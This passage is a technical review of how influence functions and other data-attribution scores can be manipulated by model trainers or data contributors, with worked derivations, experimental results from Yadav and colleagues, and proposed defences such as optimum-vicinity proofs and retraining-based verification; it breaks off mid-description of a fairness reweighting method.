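# Attacks on training-data attribution: how far results from convex models hold for deep networks

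## Influence scores, convex models and attacks on attribution

Data attribution methods score each training example for its contribution to the trained model's behaviour. This behaviour may be a single output, such as the label a classifier gives one photograph, or performance on a whole test set. Researchers built the methods mainly to understand and repair models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists explaining predictions, debugging, valuing data, finding poisoned or mislabelled examples and curating training sets among the uses.

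In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used influence scores to debug a logistic regression trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They had deliberately dropped most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang scored each training patient's influence on one of those errors, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. In a second experiment, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset and ranked the emails by self-influence, an example's influence score on itself. Checking emails in that order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss.

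Nobody in either experiment gains from a wrong score, but people could if scores determined payments. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from the idea that people should be paid for the data they generate, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, had in mind the division of profits among data contributors. For generative models, the proposal is to pay authors according to how strongly their work influenced each output. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, report such calls from researchers, commercial attribution companies and the bodies that collect royalties for artists. One of these bodies, the Canadian performing-rights organisation SOCAN, is developing attribution tools with Musical AI and eventually aims to use them to pay songwriters, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI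 to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026).

When a developer pays contributors by influence score, contributors want higher scores for the same data. The developer wants lower scores, or at least wants the top scores to fall on data it already owns. Some developers also use influence scores to make a later model fairer, which gives anyone who would prefer an unfair model a non-financial reason to corrupt the scores. Even so, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that the attribution literature rarely considers participants who manipulate scores on purpose.

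### Deriving the influence function

Most of the attacks in the following sections target influence functions or methods derived from them. An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a test loss changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. Koh and Liang derive it in an appendix, using only calculus and one strong assumption.

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, with any penalty on large parameters folded into L. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

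R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the minimiser of

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so θ̂(ε) is the same point whatever the optimiser and wherever it starts. Without strict convexity, a second training run could reach different parameters at the same weight ε, so θ̂ would not be a function of ε.

At the minimum the gradient is zero:

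∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term contributes H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second contributes ∇L(z, θ̂), plus a piece that vanishes because ε multiplies it. So

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.

Solving for dθ̂/dε means inverting H, and here the derivation leans on convexity again. Koh and Liang assume that H is positive definite, which guarantees an inverse, and treat this as part of strict convexity. It is in fact slightly more: the function θ⁴ is strictly convex, yet its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Adding a squared penalty on the parameters to a convex loss secures both properties at once. With the inverse in hand,

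dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

and the chain rule carries the movement of the parameters over to the loss at a test point:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient on the right is the pull that example z exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the training loss has little curvature. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change in test loss. The score for a whole test set is the sum of the scores for its points. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

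In logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1, the formula becomes

I(z, z_test) = −y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The factor σ(−y θᵀx) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. Examples that the model fits badly therefore get larger scores, other things equal, and several attacks exploit exactly this.

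### The mean of four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, which it predicts for every input. The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and the data value. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ̂/dε = 6. Removing 10 means ε = −1/4, which gives an estimated shift of −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

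The estimate differs from the true change because it uses the Hessian of all four points, while removing one point leaves only three quarters of that curvature. Dividing the estimate of −1.5 by 0.75 gives the true change of −2. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true change, so it falls short by a fraction 1/n. That shortfall is a quarter here and negligible with 50,000 examples, at least for a loss this simple.

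Now add a test value of 2 and score every example against it.

| Training value | Gradient at θ = 4 | Influence score I | Predicted change in test loss on removal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | +12 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The estimates have the correct signs and ordering, but their sizes are all wrong. For the value 10, the predicted fall of 3 in test loss is impossible, because the loss starts at 2 and a squared loss cannot be negative. The scores also add up to zero, as they do at any exact minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. No example's score can therefore rise without others falling.

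Because of the minus sign in the formula, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss. The example with value 10 is harmful for this test point, and the example with value 1 is the most helpful. Later sections use the same sign convention.

Published papers use different sign conventions for influence, so comparing them requires care. Koh and Liang use the formula above but call an example helpful when −I is large. Park and colleagues write the influence function without the minus sign and treat the highest-scoring examples as the most helpful. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) define influence as the model's output after removal minus its output before, the reverse of the difference that Park and colleagues estimate. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) interpret a positive score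 as reinforcing the model's behaviour, which is helpful if the behaviour is a correct answer and harmful if it is a loss.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) appeared in revised form as *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (2026). The 2024 version is awkward because it keeps the minus sign but ranks examples in decreasing order, with the most money for the highest. Taken literally, that rule would pay most for the value 10 in the table. A success rate for pushing an example up such a list measures changes in rank, but does not show that the attacker made the example look helpful.

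### TRAK and Data Shapley

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, extends attribution to deep networks by turning a trained network back into a logistic regression. It first replaces the network's output with its linear approximation around the final parameters, so that each example's gradient takes the place of its input features. Those gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, possibly billions, and a random projection shrinks them while roughly preserving their inner products. The third step applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, in simplified form:

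τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ).

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the test example and of training example i, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label. The full formula also has a denominator that makes the same kind of correction as the one from −1.5 to −2 above, but Park and colleagues dropped it after finding that it had little effect. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and shrinks the scores so that small ones become zero. The calculation is convex from the first step onwards, but it uses gradients from a network whose training was not convex. Tong and colleagues find that the resulting order of examples can differ a good deal from the true one, though the scores still separate strongly influential examples from weak ones.

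Data Shapley, due to Ghorbani and Zou, starts from fairness conditions instead of derivatives. An example that never changes performance, whatever subset of the data it joins, should get zero. Two examples that always add the same amount should get the same value, and values should add up when performance scores do. Up to a constant C, only one formula satisfies all of this:

φᵢ = C Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

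where V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S and the sum runs over all subsets without i. Simple leave-one-out looks only at the last step, from n − 1 examples to n, so two identical examples can each score nothing because the other one covers for it. The price is a number of training runs that grows exponentially with n. In practice Ghorbani and Zou add examples in random orders, retrain as they go, record each gain, and stop when further gains become negligible. They treat the learning algorithm as a black box, and nothing in the definition requires convexity or even a gradient.

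### Why frozen features give a convex model

Many attribution experiments use a deep network only to process the data, then study a convex model trained on the result. They usually take an already trained network, remove its last layer, and run every image through the rest once. Yadav and colleagues did this with ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and got 2,048 numbers per image. They then trained a linear classifier on those numbers and computed influence scores for that classifier alone.

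The classifier's outputs are W h(x), where h(x) is the vector of frozen features and W holds the weights still being trained. Since h does not depend on W, the outputs are linear in W. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the outputs, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss is convex in W. Koh and Liang likewise note that training only the top layer of the Inception network in their image experiments is equivalent to logistic regression on its features.

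Without a penalty, the loss is convex but not strictly convex. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, so the minimum is not unique, and if the classes separate perfectly, no minimum exists. Adding a small squared penalty on W ensures that there is exactly one minimum.

Two trainable layers are enough to make the loss non-convex. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can be trained to map 1 to 1 with the loss ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If it were convex, it would also be zero halfway between them, at (0, 0), but it is ½ there. Every a and b with ab = 1 minimizes the loss, so the minima form curves, along which the Hessian has no inverse. The point (0, 0) is a stationary point, meaning that the gradient is zero there, but it is not a minimum.

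Researchers can still compute an influence score in such cases. Koh and Liang make the Hessian invertible by adding a damping term, a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. According to Deng and colleagues, other researchers substitute approximations such as the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative eigenvalues. With these changes, the score is no longer guaranteed to estimate the effect of a full retraining. How well it does so in practice has to be tested, and the evidence for networks is mixed.

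### Who attacks, and what changes

An attacker can change the model or the data. In a model-side attack, the training data stay the same and the attacker changes the trained parameters. In the setup used by Yadav and colleagues, the scores are calculated honestly, but the party that trains the model outputs a different one with similar test accuracy and scores that suit it better. Publishing invented scores would be riskier. Genuine influence scores come from a product of matrices whose rank is limited by the number of features, and Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test points could detect a fabricated table by checking its rank. Keating and colleagues also treat the developer as the attacker, but they give an independent party the authentic data, the deployed model and control of the scoring, so the developer can influence the scores only through how it trains the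 model further.

In a data-side attack, the attacker is a contributor who controls only some of the training examples. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, describe a developer who collects data periodically and a malicious provider who uses what it learned in one round to alter its contribution to the next. The provider may make only small changes to real examples. For each test point, the developer pays a fixed amount to the k highest-scoring training examples, because lower scores are considered less reliable. The provider tries to increase its compensation share, which is the fraction of top-k places across all test points that its examples hold. With 100 test points and k = 10, there are 1,000 places, so a provider whose examples hold 150 of them has a share of 15%.

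Attacks also differ in whether they change only an example's score or its actual effect as well. In the four-number example, suppose a developer publishes θ = 3 instead of the honest 4. The score of the value 10 for the test value 2, recomputed at θ = 3, drops from 12 to 7. The data have not changed, so anyone who retrains honestly with and without the 10 will find the same shift as before. Suppose instead that the contributor of the 10 submits a 20. The mean rises to 6.5 and removing the example now shifts it by −4.5, so the example's effect has grown and a higher score in absolute terms would be accurate. The problem in this second case is a payment rule that rewards effect whether or not anyone wanted it.

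Keating and colleagues say that a successful attack must lower the payment while the model keeps the value it got from the data. A developer who deletes the authors' books and pays them nothing does not meet this definition, because the developer has stopped relying on the books.

Convexity matters most for attacks that alter the model. With a strictly convex loss, honest training to convergence leads to one set of parameters, and anyone who holds the training data can check whether the gradient there is zero. Altered parameters fail this check, and their influence scores no longer estimate the effect of retraining, because the derivation of those scores assumes a zero gradient. A deep network has no single correct set of parameters to check against. Many different settings fit the same data about equally well, and a developer can reach one with convenient scores through ordinary training.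 Attacks that alter the data, however, are harder on deep networks. In a strictly convex model the final parameters depend only on the data, so a change worked out on a good copy of the data should carry over to the real model. In a network, the change also has to survive a random starting point and training order that the attacker never sees.

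## Raising a training point's rank in logistic regression

Honest training of a strictly convex model leads to only one set of parameters, θ̂, but test accuracy can stay almost level for some distance around it. People who receive a classifier usually check its test accuracy, so they may not notice that its parameters were altered. Yadav and colleagues use this in their attack. The attacker trains the model, perhaps in collusion with one of the companies that sold it data, and wants a particular training example to rank among the k highest-scoring ones. To raise its rank, the attacker changes only the parameters, from θ̂ to a nearby θ′.

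In the four-number example, the model predicts a single number θ, whose honest value is 4. The score of a training value z for the test value 2 is (θ − 2)(z − θ), so at θ = 4 the value 10 ranks first and the value 1 last. If the attacker publishes θ = 1.5 instead, the scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 become 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 and −4.25, which reverses the ranking. The altered model also predicts the test value better than the honest one does, so a buyer who checks only test performance has no reason to object.

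### The attack objective

With thousands of parameters the attacker cannot read a suitable θ′ off a formula and has to search for one. The obvious approach is to maximise the target's own score. Rank depends on the other examples too, though, and a change that adds 5 to the target's score and 8 to everyone else's is no help. Yadav and colleagues therefore minimise the average lead of the examples that are ahead of the target:

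(1/|S|) Σ I(z) − I(z_target), subject to dist(θ̂, θ′) ≤ C.

All scores are computed over the whole test set at the altered parameters θ′. The sum runs over S, the set of training examples that score higher than the target. The radius C limits how far the attacker may move the parameters. A larger radius gives the attacker more room to rearrange the scores but usually reduces accuracy more.

This search is non-convex even though the learner is convex, because the attacker minimises a combination of influence scores instead of the training loss. Each score is a product of a test gradient, an inverse Hessian and a training gradient, all of which change with θ. In the four-number example, the score of the value 10 is (θ − 2)(10 − θ), which rises from 0 at θ = 2 to 16 at θ = 6 and falls back to 0 at θ = 10. An attacker who starts near θ = 6 can lower the score by moving θ in either direction,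 and the two directions lead to quite different values of θ.

Another complication is that the set S changes during the search. Suppose two examples are ahead of the target, by 0.1 and by 10, so the average lead is 5.05. When the target overtakes the nearer one, its rank improves but the average lead jumps to about 10. Yadav and colleagues found that the objective still kept falling in practice, and that the search got stuck less often than a version that lowered only the current top k. To deal with the remaining bad solutions, they start the search from several random points within the radius and keep the best result.

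### Differentiating through the inverse Hessian

To search by gradient descent, the attacker must differentiate the objective, which contains H⁻¹, with respect to θ′. The largest classifier in these experiments has about 207,000 weights, so H would have some 43 billion entries. Computing scores without storing H was already routine. An iterative method estimates H⁻¹v for a given vector v from repeated products of H with vectors. Differentiating through those iterations is harder because the software has to keep the intermediate results in memory.

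Yadav and colleagues get round this in two steps. They first replace the objective with a weighted sum of scores that has the same value and the same gradient at the current θ′. For the average lead, the weights are 1/|S| for each example in S, −1 for the target and 0 for the rest. A weighted sum of influence scores collapses into one expression,

v₁ᵀ H⁻¹ v₂,

where v₁ is minus the summed test gradient and v₂ is the weighted sum of the training gradients. So each update needs two inverse-Hessian products, however many training examples there are.

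The second step uses the rule for differentiating an inverse, d(H⁻¹) = −H⁻¹ (dH) H⁻¹. Write u₁ = H⁻¹v₁ and u₂ = H⁻¹v₂. Then the derivative is

(dv₁)ᵀu₂ + u₁ᵀ(dv₂) − u₁ᵀ(dH)u₂.

No inverse has to be differentiated any more. The attacker computes u₁ and u₂ once, freezes them as constants, and lets the software differentiate

v₁ᵀu₂ + u₁ᵀv₂ − u₁ᵀHu₂.

At the current parameters, all three terms have the same size, so the expression equals the original objective, and its gradient is also correct. The last term contains H only in a product with a vector, which standard software computes efficiently. For the model with about 207,000 weights, one forward and backward pass previously did not fit on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, but with this expression it took 7 GB. For a model with 5,000 parameters, memory use fell from 8 GB to 1.7 GB.

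This algebra works wherever H, or H plus a damping term, has an inverse, so it doesn't require a convex loss and also applies to damped influence scores for a deep network. The obstacle for deep networks is their size. ResNet50, which supplied the features for these experiments, has about 25 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest classifier that Yadav and colleagues attacked.

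### Success rates on three image datasets

The experiments use the frozen-feature design, with one linear classifier for each of three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles), Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) and Caltech-101 (objects of 101 kinds). For each dataset, Yadav and colleagues drew 50 training images at random and tried to raise them into the top k one at a time. Each attempt used 100 optimisation steps from each of 5 random starts, with two step sizes and four radii between 0.05 and 0.5. The success rate is the fraction of the 50 targets that reached the top k.

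| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Trained weights | Honest accuracy | Success, at most 3 points lost | Success, no limit (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 20,480 | 89.8% | 0.64 | 0.90 (5.5) |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 101 | 206,848 | 94.9% | 0.74 | 0.85 (7.1) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 37 | 75,776 | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.94 (5.3) |

In this table, an attack succeeds if the image ranks first (k = 1). A random CIFAR-10 image has a 1 in 50,000 chance of already ranking first, so a success rate of 0.64 is very high. Each rate is the best over the radii tried, which slightly overstates the attack's success. The ablation below ends with the same six numbers labeled k = 10. Reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The Caltech-101 count may also have differed slightly from 50, since 0.85 of 50 is not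 a whole number.

How much a three-point loss of accuracy matters depends on the classifier. Without the attack, the Caltech-101 model gets 5.1% of test images wrong, so losing three points would increase its errors by almost 60%. For CIFAR-10 the increase would be about 30%. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect could well notice the drop, but one who sees only the published model has nothing to compare it with.

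As a baseline, Yadav and colleagues trained the classifier with a very large weight on the target's loss, trying weights from 10 up to 10¹⁸. This rarely worked. Success rates were high only for large k and with a massive loss of accuracy, and in some settings no weight produced a single success. The reason is probably that the model ends up fitting a heavily weighted example well, so the example's gradient shrinks. Under the influence formula, this also shrinks its influence score, which the attacker needs to raise.

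These figures are from the 2024 preprint, in which Yadav and colleagues leave attacks on large models to future work. The abstract of their 2026 conference version again mentions only logistic regression, on ResNet features and tabular data. The tabular experiments test a cruder attack that multiplies all the weights by a constant.

### Are smaller training sets easier to attack?

Yadav and colleagues expected the attack to work better on small training sets, where a training point has fewer others to outrank, and they take the high success rates on the Pet dataset as confirmation. When the loss of accuracy is limited to three percentage points, the success rate does rise as the training set gets smaller, but the comparison covers only three datasets, which also differ in many other ways.

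Sampling error alone makes the ordering uncertain. With 50 targets, the standard error of each rate in that column is between 5 and 7 percentage points. The 24-point gap between Pet and CIFAR-10 is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The gap between Pet and Caltech-101 is under two standard errors, and the gap between Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10 is about one. Without the accuracy limit, CIFAR-10 has a higher rate than Caltech-101 despite having seven times as many training images. That difference is also within sampling error, but it hardly supports the explanation.

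The number of weights per training image is a plausible alternative explanation. The CIFAR-10 classifier has about 0.4, compared with 21 for Pet and 30 for Caltech-101. When weights far outnumber examples, the attacker can move the parameters in many directions that barely affect the predictions but may still change the scores a lot. The datasets also differ in number of classes, honest accuracy and image similarity. Attacking random subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes could separate these factors, since the classes and the number of weights would stay the same.

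The ratio of weights to examples also affects how accurate the influence scores are before any manipulation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that influence functions are often imprecise when the number of parameters is comparable to or larger than the number of examples, even in logistic regression, and that they tend to underestimate the effect of removing data. Pet and Caltech-101 are both in that regime, so the image that the attack displaces may not have been the most influential one. Yadav and colleagues treat the accuracy of influence scores as a separate question. Their success rates compare influence scores before and after the manipulation, and they do not check either ranking against leave-one-out retraining.

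### Which parts of the attack matter

An ablation adds the components one at a time. In each cell, the first number is the success rate when accuracy drops by at most three points, and the second is the best success rate with no limit on the drop.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's score only | 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Also lower the current top k | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
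| Lower everything above the target instead | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Add several random starts | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.94 |

Even the simplest version of the attack succeeds about half the time within the accuracy limit. Most of the improvement over it comes from taking the competitors into account. Random starts add almost nothing under this limit, giving two more successes out of 50 on CIFAR-10 and none on the other datasets. They help once the attacker can move further, as one would expect if the objective is fairly well behaved near θ̂ and gets rougher with distance. These experiments don't indicate how rough the objective would be for a deep network.

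Yadav and colleagues find that targets that start near the top or bottom of the honest ranking are much easier to promote than those in the middle. Scores at the extremes change more when the parameters change. The four-number example shows the same pattern. The value 1 goes from last place to first once θ drops below 2, while 2 and 3 do not rank first at any θ. A trainer can therefore find it easier to promote an example with a large score of the wrong sign than one with little influence.

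Taken literally, the formula in the 2024 preprint ranks harmful examples first. This sign problem matters less because both ends of the ranking are easy to manipulate, and reversing the list only swaps them. The success rates for making an example look helpful may well be similar, but the preprint doesn't report them separately.

A vendor will usually have sold more than one image, so the trainer can repeat the attack on different members of a set of targets. Yadav and colleagues tested sets of up to 100 with the three-point accuracy limit. The success rate was higher for larger sets at every k. It fell as k grew, the reverse of what happens with a single target, because the vendor's images then had more places to fill. A large catalogue helps a colluding vendor because it doesn't matter to the vendor which of its images gets paid for, and the trainer can concentrate on the ones whose rank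 is easiest to raise.

So far, the trainer has known which test images would be used to compute the scores. If the scores are recomputed on unseen test images from the same source, the target tends to fall in the ranking. The attack then succeeds more often when the target only has to stay in the top k for a large k, since a target that drops from first to eighth is still in the top ten. A payment rule that rewards many places is therefore easier to exploit than one that rewards a single place, and keeping the test set secret gives only partial protection.

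### Examples that can never reach the top

The attack never reached 100% success, even with a large radius, and Yadav and colleagues prove that no attack on logistic regression can always succeed. For every k there is a training set, a test set and a target such that no choice of parameters puts the target in the top k.

The proof is a construction with d input features. Let e₁ be the input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The test set is a single point, e₁ with label +1, and the target is a copy of it. A rival training example has the opposite input, −e₁, and the same label +1, so any change that makes the model better at classifying the target makes it worse at classifying the rival. The other d − 1 training examples each have a single 1 in one of the remaining positions.

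Since the inputs do not overlap except in the first position, the Hessian is diagonal and the scores follow directly from the logistic formula. With θ₁ for the first parameter,

- the target scores −½(d + 1)e^(−θ₁),
- the rival scores +½(d + 1),
- all the others score 0.

(The published proof uses slightly different constants with the same signs.) The target ranks last whatever the parameters are. A trainer can bring its score arbitrarily close to zero by increasing θ₁, but cannot raise it above zero. Adding k copies of the rival, each with a positive score, keeps the target out of the top k. The result also holds under the opposite ranking order if the target and rival exchange roles.

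The theorem does not establish how common such examples are, because it concerns one test point and a dataset built for the purpose, while the experiments sum influence over thousands of photographs. It also does not explain most of the failures. On CIFAR-10, 18 of the 50 attempts failed under the accuracy limit, but 13 of those 18 targets could be reached without it. The other 5 may be impossible to reach, or the search may have missed a solution.

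Part of the argument also holds for deep networks. If a training example is identical to the only test point and has gradient g, its score is −gᵀH⁻¹g, which is negative for any positive definite H. At a stationary point, the scores of all the training examples add up to zero, so some other example must have a positive score. The identical example therefore cannot rank first in a deep network at a stationary point with a positive definite Hessian. In logistic regression, the construction works at every θ, including the non-stationary ones an attacker would choose, because the input features are fixed. In a network where all layers are trained, the gradients of target and rival can change direction relative to each other as the parameters change, so this construction gives no guarantee away from a stationary point.

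### Testing the scores for consistency

A trainer could avoid all this optimisation by inventing the scores. The rank test that Yadav and colleagues describe makes this riskier. Each honest score is the product of a test gradient and a vector that depends only on the training example and the model,

I(zᵢ, z_test) = ∇L(z_test)ᵀ cᵢ, with cᵢ = −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ).

An auditor who knows the published parameters can compute the test gradients. The auditor submits enough test points to solve for every cᵢ, then submits new test points and predicts their scores. The predictions match honestly computed scores but not arbitrary numbers.

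The test needs roughly as many test points as the model has parameters before any checking can begin. That is about 20,000 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but the standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. The test also establishes only that the scores are linear in the test gradient, so a trainer can pass by inventing the vectors cᵢ and computing every score from them with the proper formula. To catch this, the auditor would need the training data in order to recompute H and the training gradients. The attack with altered parameters also passes, because its scores are genuine scores of the published model.

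### Checking that the model is at a minimum

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences but test neither. One is to check that the published model is at least at a local minimum of the training loss. In a strictly convex model, any change an attacker made to the parameters would fail an exact version of this check.

Real training stops a little short of the minimum, so the check needs a tolerance. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, work out how a small gradient limits the distance to the true minimum. If the training loss includes a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², then

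‖θ′ − θ̂‖ ≤ ‖∇R(θ′)‖ / λ.

The penalty makes the gradient grow at a rate of at least λ as one moves away from the minimum, so a small gradient implies a small distance from the minimum. One can compute the bound without knowing θ̂. In the four-number example, the curvature, which corresponds to λ, is 1, and the gradient at the altered value θ = 1.5 is −2.5. The bound is therefore 2.5, which equals the distance to the unaltered value of 4.

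The check requires the training data, which a developer may not want to show. Tan and colleagues therefore embed it in a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the bound is below an agreed ε. On five tabular datasets of 30,000 to a million rows, they proved that logistic regression models lay within 0.0073 to 0.0084 of the optimum. The proofs took from 13 minutes to almost five hours.

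It is less clear how much influence scores can vary within such a small ball. Tan and colleagues measured how predictions vary, using 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum. None of these models changed the predicted label of a test point if the optimal model gave it a probability outside the range 0.45 to 0.55. Inside that range, between 10% and 16% of the points changed label in at least one model. Rankings would probably behave similarly, so examples with nearly equal scores can still swap places, but a target far down the list should stay there. The smallest radius in the targeted attack was 0.05, six to seven times the proven bounds, but distances are not really comparable between models with different features and numbers of weights.

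The check also depends on what the parties agreed the trainer would minimise. Each choice of penalty, features and preprocessing has its own minimum, so a trainer who can choose among them after seeing the scores can look for a minimum that favours the target and still pass the check. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix those choices before training.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to networks trained in full, because the model is no longer the solution of a convex problem. A small gradient shows that the parameters are near some stationary point, but there may be many others with different scores. Honestly trained networks are also rarely at a stationary point when training ends, so a strict check on the gradient would reject them along with the altered ones.

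### Proving the training run, or retraining

The second defence that Yadav and colleagues propose is a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This would rule out parameters that come from optimising the attack objective. The defence doesn't rely on convexity, and such proofs exist for neural networks. They verify every training step, but the trainer can still choose the random seed. Tan and colleagues show that the choice of seed matters even for logistic regression. They trained models with 1,000 different seeds on each dataset and measured the share of confidently classified test points whose predicted label changed for at least one seed. It ranged from 1.5% to 13.5% across the datasets. A dishonest trainer could run all the seeds, pick the most convenient model, and give a valid proof for it.

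Training a strictly convex model for longer removes the trainer's freedom to change the ranking by choosing a seed. This isn't true of a network, so the trainer could compute influence scores for the run from each seed and publish the run in which the target example ranks highest. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues tested how far a target example can rise this way. If the parties generated the seed jointly after committing to the data, that would at least prevent the search.

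A verifier can also ignore the published model and train a few models independently. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk, 2025) gives a protocol for this, with scores defined through retraining instead of derivatives. Each training example gets a number aᵢ, which is added if the example is in the training subset and subtracted if it is left out. The total should predict the output of a model trained on that subset. The protocol treats training as a black box, so it suits deep networks as well as convex models. Finding good scores takes a lot of computation. Karchmer and colleagues mention that Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to do it. Checking scores should take much less computation.

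Training on some random subsets and checking how well the scores predict the results is not enough to verify the scores, as Karchmer and colleagues point out. If the mean squared error is 0.22, the verifier can't tell whether this is the best possible or whether other scores would achieve 0.022. A developer who pays in proportion to the scores could halve them all and save half the money. The error would grow, but nobody would recognise it as too large. The verifier should estimate how far the error is above the lowest achievable one. This doesn't require computing the best scores, and the number of retrainings grows as 1/ε³ for a tolerance ε, or as 1/ε² if the verifier hands part of the work to the developer and spot-checks it. Neither number depends on the size of the dataset.

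This guarantee is strong for the scores as a whole but much weaker for the rank of a single example, so the protocol is better suited to catching a developer who halves everyone's payments than one who moves a single photograph to the top of the list. If a developer starts from the best scores and adds β to one of them, the mean squared error rises by only β². To detect the change, the verifier needs ε below β², which takes on the order of 1/β⁴ retrainings. Halving β therefore multiplies the number of retrainings by sixteen. β can be small when there are many examples. Suppose the model outputs lie between −1 and 1 and each subset includes each example with probability one half. The squares of the best scores then add up to at most 1, so with 50,000 examples a typical score is no larger than about 0.0045. Taking the formula at face value and ignoring constants, detecting a change of that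 size would take billions of retrainings.

An honest developer may fail the check too. Karchmer and colleagues warn that if the developer uses an approximation that takes less compute, such as an influence function, its scores can be so far from the best ones that a strict verifier rejects them. To accept those scores, the verifier has to widen its tolerance to cover the approximation error, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance.

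## Changing influence scores by scaling a model's weights

The targeted attack needs a long search for suitable parameters, but Yadav and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no search. The trainer multiplies all the weights by a positive constant λ. A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 predicts the sign of θᵀx, and λθᵀx has the same sign, so the scaled model makes the same predictions as the original on every input. Its influence scores, however, are different. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it disturbs the scores without promoting a chosen example. This is of little use to a vendor who wants to be paid, but it may be enough for someone who wants a fairness method based on influence scores to fail.

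### A fairness method that relies on influence scores

The attack targets a method that Li and Liu (2022) proposed in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*. The method trains a base model normally, uses influence scores to choose which training examples to give less weight, and trains a final model on the reweighted data.

Yadav and colleagues measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

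|Pr(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)|,

where ŷ is the prediction and a marks the group. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points.

For each training example, Li and Liu compute two numbers from the base model. Uᵢ is the predicted change in validation loss if example i is removed, which is −I/n in the notation used so far. Fᵢ is the predicted change in the fairness gap f, and has the gradient of the gap where Uᵢ has the gradient of the validation loss:

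Fᵢ = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) / n.

Counts of yes-or-no predictions have no useful gradient, so f has to use a smooth substitute such as the predicted probabilities. A linear program then chooses a reduction wᵢ for each example:

minimise Σ wᵢ subject to Σ wᵢFᵢ = −f, Σ wᵢUᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1.

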